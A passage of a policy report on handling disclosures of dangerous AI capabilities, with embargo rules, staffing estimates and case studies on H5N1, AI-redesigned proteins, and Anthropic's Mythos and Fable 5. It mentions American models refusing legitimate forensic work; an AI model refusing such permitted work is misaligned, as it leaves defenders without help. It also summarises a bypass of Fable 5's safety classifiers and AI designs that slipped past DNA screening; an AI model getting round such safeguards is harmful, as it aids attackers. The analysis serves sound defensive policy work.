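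The unit should base its speed on how severe the danger is and how soon others could have the capability. It would act within a day if the danger is extreme and others could have the capability within a year, or if the danger is serious and they could have it within three months. It would give other reports of serious or extreme danger to a specialist within two weeks, and track the rest.

The other two answers determine which action makes sense. If anyone can already use the capability, as with the Toronto worm, secrecy gains little and the unit should warn widely. If a defence exists but few people have installed it, each day of private warning gives more people time to protect themselves. If there is no defence, a broad private warning mostly spreads knowledge of the danger, so the unit should tell only the people who might develop one.

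The unit has to forecast the time until wider access, and it will sometimes be badly wrong. Analysts should record each forecast and later compare it with what happened. They should also compare each new model with both its immediate predecessor and a model from a year earlier. Several experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal worried that small improvements could add up to a serious danger without any one of them causing alarm.

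### How long to keep a warning private

CERT/CC's usual embargo is 45 days, but the parties to a case often want different periods. Suppose a researcher proposes 90 days and a software company prefers 30. Under CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes*, they accept 30 days immediately and then negotiate an extension. Both already agree to the first 30 days, and rejecting the shorter offer could leave them with no embargo at all.

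This would be a poor rule for a capability with no defence, because the least patient participant could force early publication. The unit should set the publication date itself after hearing from everyone. It could not stop an outside researcher from publishing sooner, but a researcher who had been consulted would have more reason to respect the date.

CERT/CC's *Early Termination* requires an embargo to end early when information about the flaw becomes public, and recommends ending it when attackers are using the flaw or have the code to do so. The parties may also publish once enough suppliers have a fix, even if others are not ready. After a leak, the software company Red Hat immediately discloses the flaw publicly so that its customers know about the risk.

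A unit dealing with a capability should not publish everything after a leak, because there may be no patch. It can confirm the danger and give protective advice the same day while still withholding the method.

Leaks become more likely as more people learn the secret. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* uses an illustrative one-in-1,000 chance that each party leaks. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1% with 10 parties, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. CERT/CC notified 1,643 suppliers about the Log4j flaw, which would give an 81% chance of a leak on the same assumption. A longer embargo also makes a leak more likely.

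The unit can reduce the risk by warning people in stages. In software, the engineers who write a patch need to know before those who install it. For a biological danger, vaccine researchers might need months, but a DNA manufacturer might need only enough time to update its screening. CERT/CC points out that staging raises a question of fairness, since a company that hears late may ask why its competitor heard early. The unit should therefore publish in advance its criteria for who hears first, such as how many people a company serves.

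PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* reports that many security researchers give suppliers 90 days, while FIRST, an international association of response teams, recommends no fixed period. For AI capabilities, a fixed period such as 45 days could be far too short for a vaccine and needlessly long for a change in software settings. Each embargo should have an end date, a measure of progress and a reason for any extension. It could be extended because defenders need more time, but not to suit a developer's planned product launch.

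### One report from start to finish

In the 2024 proposal's cyber scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the finding, and agencies work with the developer to find and repair the flaws. When a hostile country develops a similar model a year later, its attacks do little damage. The version below adds an invented outside evaluator, disagreement and timetable.

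| Time | Events | The unit's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 09:00 | The model breaks into 28 of 40 replica water and power networks. Its predecessor managed 2. | None yet |
| Day 0, 14:00 | The developer reports the result as serious and sends the regulator a short notice. | Call back on a known number to confirm that the report is genuine |
| Day 0, 16:00 | The evaluator files its own report and rates the danger extreme. | Use the higher rating for now |
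| Day 1 | The developer limits access to 12 named staff. | Tell CISA and the Energy Department about the danger but not the method |
| Day 3 | Testers switch on intrusion monitoring in the replicas, and the model's successes fall to 12 of 40. | Give priority to utilities without monitoring |
| Day 4 | A second developer says its own model is close to the same ability. | Shorten the forecast for wider access from twelve months to six |
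| Day 10 | Three equipment makers learn which flaws the model used. | Begin a 45-day embargo |
| Day 50 | Two makers have patches. The third asks for 60 more days. | Grant 14 |
| Day 55 | The embargo ends for the two patched products. | Publish the flaws and the patches |
| Day 58 | An unconnected researcher publishes the third maker's flaw. | End that embargo and issue protective advice the same day |
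| Day 70 | Most large utilities have installed the patches. | Publish a general account of the capability without the method |
| Day 180 | A survey finds that many small utilities have not. | Ask the state agencies that work with them to help |

The developer and the evaluator disagreed about what the replicas showed. The developer pointed out that the replicas lacked the monitoring that large utilities use. The evaluator replied that many small utilities lack it too. Both had interests at stake, since a lower rating would make it easier for the developer to release the model and a dramatic finding could bring the evaluator attention.

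The unit asked each side which result would change its mind and then ran that test, so it did not have to decide who was more trustworthy. The developer was right that monitoring helped, and the evaluator was right that the danger remained extreme for utilities without it. The unit therefore knew to warn those utilities first.

Some disagreements will remain after every available test. The unit can then use the higher rating for measures that are easy to reverse, such as restricting access or alerting a few specialists. Delaying a release for months costs much more and needs stronger evidence. The regulator, which will already have received the short notice, would in any case decide whether to delay.

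### Staff and cost

The 2024 proposal estimated that a coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Staff would cost $6 million, or $400,000 per person. Another $1.5 million would go to technology, and the rest to outreach and training. The cost per report would be about $80,000 for 100 reports and $8,000 for 1,000.

The time available per report is a better guide to whether the estimate is realistic. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes about five people. The other ten have 18,000 hours between them, or 180 hours per report for 100 reports and 18 for 1,000. METR's work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach took three people six days on site, or about 144 hours at eight hours a day, not counting any work off site.

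The estimate of 100 to 1,000 reports assumed that most would come from five to ten companies testing their models roughly every quarter. If five companies each reported on five capabilities every quarter, they would send 100 reports a year. The estimate may still be about right for capability reports from the leading developers, but a unit that also covers incidents, near misses and threats will receive many more. Matias and Zhang note that by early 2026, developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, so reports could come from far more than ten companies.

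A year's work might now look like this, again with invented figures:

| Work | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports | 150 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Other reports from researchers, employees and suppliers | 600 | 8 | 4,800 |
| Entries in developers' monthly logs | 2,400 | 0.5 | 1,200 |
| Full investigations | 10 | 800 | 8,000 |

The 23,000 hours would occupy about 13 people. With five more for the duty desk and seven managers, lawyers and security staff, the unit would need 25 people. At the proposal's rates, it would cost about $12 million, more than the current budget of CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. This excludes the cost of testing advanced models, a task the 2024 proposal assigned to CAISSI's predecessor.

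AI tools could speed up some of this work, especially reading logs. But METR found that the agents it used for analysis were often unreliable, and a unit that relied on one developer's model would be using it to assess reports about that same developer. Staff should check a sample of the results by hand and keep sensitive reports off developers' servers.

### Signs that the system is failing

The US tip line for online child abuse shows the danger of receiving many reports that are hard to tell apart. Online platforms must report abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that reports had grown steadily over a decade, largely because social media had more accounts, and described the centre as close to breaking point.

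*How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a Stanford Internet Observatory study that draws on interviews with 66 people, found that the main problem was not knowing which reports to investigate first, rather than their volume. Police could receive two reports that each described a person uploading a single file, with no way to tell which might lead to a child in danger and which might lead nowhere. Some platforms left important fields blank, and technology companies hired away the centre's staff. The interviewees still considered the tip line enormously valuable. Techdirt cites estimates that between 5% and 7.6% of reports lead to arrests in the United States, but many of the reports concern people in other countries.

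In an AI unit, the same problem would appear as a growing backlog and an increasing share of reports that analysts close without requesting more evidence. The unit should reopen a random sample of low-priority reports every quarter, because reviewing only its successes would not show what it missed. It should also tell developers which details make a report useful.

That advice carries a legal risk when reports are about users. A US appeals court held in 2016 that the tip line's operator counts as part of the government or its agent. If the operator told platforms what to search for, courts might treat the platforms' searches as warrantless government searches and exclude the evidence. An AI unit that told developers to search customers' conversations could cause the same problem, though asking developers for better evidence about their own models should not.

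The unit usually learns of a leak when a journalist calls or a detail from a warning appears online. It can trace some leaks by wording the warning slightly differently for different recipients. Several leaks from one stage of the process suggest that the unit is telling too many people too early.

Some warnings reach an agency that does not consider the problem its job. The Frontier Model Forum observes that information can fail to reach those who need it when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving or acting on it. The sign of this is that several offices have acknowledged a warning but none has named a person in charge. The unit should record who owns the case within 24 hours and keep the case itself if it cannot find an owner. The 2024 proposal included a plan for this situation in cases involving models that act on their own.

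Repeated extensions without new progress and defenders who have stopped asking for updates are signs that an embargo has become indefinite, though the delay can look like patience. CERT/CC advises that a researcher need not wait indefinitely for a supplier that is making no progress. An AI unit could publish the number and age of its open embargoes without describing them, and require its head to approve any second extension.

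If finders hear nothing back, they may stop reporting, as participants in CISA's threat exchange did after the service deteriorated. The total number of reports may not fall for a while because new finders replace those who leave. Better measures are how many of last year's finders have reported again and what share of finders learned the result of their report within 30 days. Even a finding of no danger, if explained, helps a researcher decide what to test next.

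### Estimating what the unit never hears

The unit can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing its own list with incidents that other people found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders independently find 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The unit therefore knew about 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40%. If those 25 are typical of all incidents, the unit's 40 reports are also 40% of the total:

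40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different incidents, so about 45 remain unknown to everyone except perhaps the companies involved. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. An overlap of 7 would give a total of 143, and an overlap of 13 would give 77.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption is unlikely to hold in AI, because a company has more reason to report an event that outsiders will probably notice. Visible incidents then appear on both lists and make the unit's coverage look better than it is.

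For example, the same figures could come from a mixture of visible and hidden incidents:

| | Reported | Found by outsiders | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible incidents | 16 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Hidden incidents | 24 | 15 | 2 | 180 |
| All incidents, calculated together | 40 | 25 | 10 | 100 |

Estimating the two groups separately gives a total of 200 incidents, twice the combined estimate. Analysts should therefore separate incidents by how visible they were, though an overlap of only two incidents makes the total for hidden incidents very uncertain.

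Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. This happens when outside researchers ignore incidents that companies have already disclosed, which makes the overlap too small. Analysts cause the same error when they fail to recognise that two accounts describe one event.

GovAI writes that the public has learned about recent incidents from independent research, government evaluators, breached companies and AI firms' own disclosures. The unit should leave the firms' disclosures out of the second, outside list, since a company that discloses an incident publicly has probably reported it too. Auditors who sample company logs at random would provide a much better list, because they could find incidents that never became public.

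### Investigating the most serious cases

For most reports, the unit only needs to know enough to warn people. A few describe incidents that deserve a full inquiry into their causes. GovAI wants independent investigations of such incidents. It argues that this year's voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

Any of three conditions should trigger an investigation: serious harm or a near miss that could easily have caused it, the same failure at several developers, or a conflict between a company's account and outside evidence. The Hugging Face breach would meet the first condition. A report that describes a dangerous capability but no incident would normally need testing instead.

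The people who receive confidential reports should not run these investigations, just as NASA receives confidential reports in aviation while the NTSB investigates accidents. A separate team could borrow specialists from universities and testing organisations. The unit should pay these specialists, and they should disclose any recent work for the developer. In such a small field, it will be difficult to find people with the right skills and no connection to the developer, so a mixed team with declared interests may be the best option.

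Investigators should choose which period to examine. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, and those dates excluded the warnings in May. Investigators also need access to staff, original logs and the model version involved. A company could ask them to remove trade secrets from the published report, but an official at the unit should decide whether to remove them, and the report should describe what kind of material is missing.

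None of this is possible if the evidence has been deleted. Platforms only have to keep material they report to the CyberTipline for 90 days, and the Stanford Internet Observatory found that they had often deleted it by the time police followed up. It recommends keeping the material for at least 180 days, and preferably a year. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 90 days, the records of the Medicare breach would have been lost a week after the company told Services Australia. Developers should routinely keep logs for at least a year, and for longer once an investigation begins.

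A short statement of the established facts could appear after 30 days, and the full findings later. GovAI also wants the lessons shared with other developers. The most direct way to check that the developer has fixed the failures is to run a test six months later that recreates the incident's conditions in a secure copy of the original environment and shows whether the new controls prevent another incident.

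## Three disclosures that were carried out

Scientists and companies have already tried to control the release of dangerous findings without a reporting unit. In 2011, two laboratories made versions of a bird flu virus, H5N1, that could spread through the air between mammals, then spent months in a dispute over whether to publish. In 2023, researchers led by Microsoft began a project that found AI could disguise dangerous proteins from companies that make DNA to order, and they quietly helped fix the problem. In April 2026, Anthropic let selected defenders use Claude Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Two months later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model's successor.

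| | Bird flu | Protein design | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Two university laboratories | Microsoft researchers | Anthropic |
| Who heard first | Journals and other flu scientists | DNA companies, screening firms and governments | Large software companies and US officials |
| Who decided | Journals and authors, on a US board's advice | The researchers and their partners | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department |
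| Private period | Eight to ten months for the methods | About 14 months | Weeks for the capability, usually up to 90 days for each flaw |
| What came out | Both papers in full | The findings, with sensitive data held back | The capability at once, flaws after repair |
| What went wrong | Review came after the experiments | Some designs still pass, and some sellers don't screen | Repairs lagged, and nobody had agreed how to handle a bypass |

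### Bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could become contagious among people. The US National Institutes of Health funded both teams. They produced versions of the virus that passed between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In August 2011 they sent papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and in September Fouchier also described his results at a conference in Malta.

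The US government did not ask the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers until then. The board, which could only advise, recommended in December that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals held the papers back, but they wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Officials could not do this in time, partly because of export and public-records laws. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva said they preferred full publication after a delay to partial publication sooner.

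The board reviewed revised versions of both papers in March and changed its mind. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Supporters thought the details would help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that the revised papers gave little immediate help to anyone planning harm. Michael Osterholm, a board member who disagreed, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

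The board never had a good option, because the viruses already existed, other scientists had heard about them, and drafts had circulated. The participants spent most of the private period arguing about publication instead of preparing defences. Unlike the board, the Dutch government had legal power. It insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the paper abroad, and he applied under protest and received one.

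The United States has since tried to move the review to the start of a project. In March 2012 it told funding agencies to look for such risks in the work they paid for, and a broader policy written in 2024 asked researchers and their institutions to assess proposals before work began. The day before that policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or contagious) and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order also allows the government to cut off a violator's life-science grants for up to five years, but this penalty has little effect on a company that pays for its own research.

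### Disguised proteins

Companies that make DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same. In October 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set out to test whether screening programs would still detect a dangerous protein rewritten this way.

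The researchers worked entirely on computers. Starting from 72 proteins of concern, they used freely available tools to design more than 70,000 variants, then ran the variants through four screening programs. The results varied widely, and the weakest program missed more than three-quarters of the variants.

The team then modeled its procedure on that of cybersecurity's emergency response teams. Before publishing, it told DNA companies, the makers of screening software and government officials, and worked with the software makers on a fix. Three of the four programs received an update. Afterwards the programs caught an average of 72% of all the variants, and 97% of those that computer models judged most likely to work. The second figure matters more, because many of the variants the programs missed had changed so much that they would probably do nothing, and flagging them would mean more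 false alarms over harmless orders. But nobody made the proteins, so the 97% figure depends on computer predictions of which ones would be dangerous.

A preprint described the work in December 2024, and *Science* published the paper in October 2025. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. Applicants must show who they are and why they need the material, and the conditions are stricter for more hazardous material. Microsoft gave the non-profit money to maintain this arrangement. *Science* had wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu paper in 2011, but nobody could provide one.

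Even the updated programs missed about 3% of the most worrying designs. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, told *MIT Technology Review* that the test looked too easy and that the repaired tools still failed often. Adam Clore, a co-author who works for a DNA manufacturer, agreed that the fix was incomplete but defended screening because a few companies dominate the American market, whereas anyone with enough resources can train a model. Clore's argument is stronger for now, but it depends on those companies continuing to screen. No general US law requires them to, and a buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen orders.

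### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic found its dangerous capability while testing its own product. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

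Britain's AI Security Institute reports an independent test of Mythos in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute had built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

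On 7 April, Anthropic announced the capability publicly but gave the model only to defenders. Eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined at the launch, and more than 40 others received access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, and said it was discussing the model with US officials.

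Once the capability was public, Anthropic relied entirely on keeping attackers from obtaining a model that had it. Announcing the capability was reasonable, because dozens of organisations were unlikely to keep it secret for long, and the announcement also alerted defenders outside the group Anthropic had chosen. But it encouraged other developers to build similar models faster and gave thieves a reason to try to steal one.

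By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, as Anthropic wrote in a second *Project Glasswing* (2026) post. Companies with their own engineers could act on what they found. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. But the volunteers who maintain free software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

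Timing explained part of the gap, since Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days and many had only just been told of the flaws. But the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the small number of repairs looked odd, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's public ledger nearly five months into the project. The ledger marked 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

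Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat the count. It understates what the project achieved because it leaves out most of what the partners fixed in their own products. It also reveals a less obvious risk of theft. Anthropic had entered only 2,736 findings in the ledger because people have to check each one first. The company was therefore holding more than 23,000 others that a thief would want, though many were probably minor or mistaken.

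### The intervention of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted defenders, and Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests) to block use of its hacking skills. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the release and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

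Two days later, Amazon called administration officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and was a Glasswing partner. At least five other companies called. According to Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, notes that the letter gave no reason but cited rules on technology that an adversary's military intelligence might use. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

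In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

#### The government's case

Officials said they had tried to avoid the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Another official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" in a Politico interview quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's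 export controls on Anthropic*. The administration thought that Mythos was more dangerous than any other model and that Anthropic, which talked so much about safety, should have taken the warning more seriously.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on officials' own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed the evaluation to the AI testing centre, another part of the Commerce Department, and said no review by other departments had been necessary.

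#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the bypass was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

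Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company says the government's testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

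#### Whether the order was justified

The public evidence on how dangerous this bypass was favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report, thought the response went far beyond what the report contained. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter to the government that, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, called the threat overstated. However, the detailed tests are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic also gave Moussouris the report. The government has not published an evaluation to compare with those tests.

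The government's better argument was uncertainty. On the morning of 12 June, the model was already in public use, and officials could not be sure whether a trick that unlocked a harmless task would also unlock a dangerous one. A pause of a day or two to find out would have been easy to defend. The order lasted 18 days and included no test that Anthropic could pass to have it lifted. It also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted defenders and lacked many of the safeguards that Amazon had got around.

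It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. A company might well decline to withdraw a product on 90 minutes' notice without seeing the evidence, and officials might honestly describe that as a refusal. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked Lutnick when the department first raised its concern and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond.

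The order also affected people outside the dispute. Five U.S. senators (2026) complained in August that customers and allies could no longer count on American models. They added that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models refused the forensic work. Stricter safeguards can therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

Since then, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for bypasses. The scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. With such a scale, both sides could have argued about the bypass's rating instead of each other's attitude. But Anthropic drafted it just after a dispute in which its own case rested on the first criterion, so someone else should decide how much each criterion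 counts.

### Who should get early access

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, and the Commerce Department later drew up its own list. Neither had published rules that an excluded hospital or water company could have used to apply. In a paper for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees warn that private selection leaves gaps, because no developer knows all the technology that essential services depend on, and that it can give the chosen companies an advantage over competitors. Comcast runs networks that would benefit from early access, but the argument also applies to a small electricity company.

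They want public answers to five questions:

1. Who is eligible?
2. What must participants do in return?
3. In what order does access widen?
4. Who coordinates the process?
5. Who writes and enforces the rules?

Glasswing partly answered the second question, since partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. In October, Anthropic partly answered the first and third by opening three levels of access to security professionals who apply, though it still decides who qualifies.

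A reporting unit could publish a short set of criteria for choosing participants. An organisation would qualify if many people depended on its systems and it could fix the problems it found, keep the model secure and agree to report the results. Requiring the ability to fix problems would exclude many volunteer projects, which are among those most in need of help, so the unit would have to pair them with a company or foundation that could supply engineers. Rejected applicants should get a reason and a chance to reapply. The unit could keep the list of participants secret if publishing it would help attackers choose targets, but the criteria should stay public.

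### What a separate unit would have changed

A finder can coordinate its own disclosure when there are few defenders and a fix exists. Both were true of the protein work. A handful of companies made the screening software, they wanted to repair it, and Microsoft had the contacts and money to bring them together. A reporting unit might have found DNA sellers outside that group and checked that they had installed the update, but it could not have made them screen their orders. A unit would have mattered much more if a graduate student whom no company had heard of had made the same discovery.

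Bird flu was the opposite case, because nobody had a fix to distribute and the possible defenders included every flu laboratory and health ministry in the world. A unit with a list of trusted recipients and a secure way to reach them could have made the board's first recommendation workable. It could also have given the scientists somewhere to ask for advice before they finished the experiments, though they might not have asked, because they saw the work as public health research. It could not have settled whether the knowledge was worth the risk, which well-informed people disagreed about after reading the same papers.

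The Mythos disclosure began like the protein case but became larger. A dozen large companies could repair their own products, but thousands of volunteers could not keep up with the flaws reported in theirs. A unit could have ranked the flaws across projects and identified those that several developers' models had reported. It could not have written the patches, so without money for engineers it would mostly have managed a longer list of unpatched flaws.

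An independent reporting unit could have helped most on the night of 11 June. Amazon could have sent its report there instead of to the White House, and the unit could have tested the method on Fable 5 and on older, publicly available models. Anthropic's later results suggest that this comparison would have answered the main question, perhaps within a day. The unit would also have protected future finders. Since June, companies have known that reporting a bypass may shut down a product worldwide, whether it belongs to a partner or to a competitor they dislike.

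But the government already had technical experts. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that did not prevent the order. A separate unit would have had the same problem unless the law gave its findings some weight. Congress could require the Commerce Department to get the unit's written assessment before restricting a model, or within 48 hours in an emergency, and to explain any decision that went against it. The department would keep its power to act, and the company would at least know what it had to fix.
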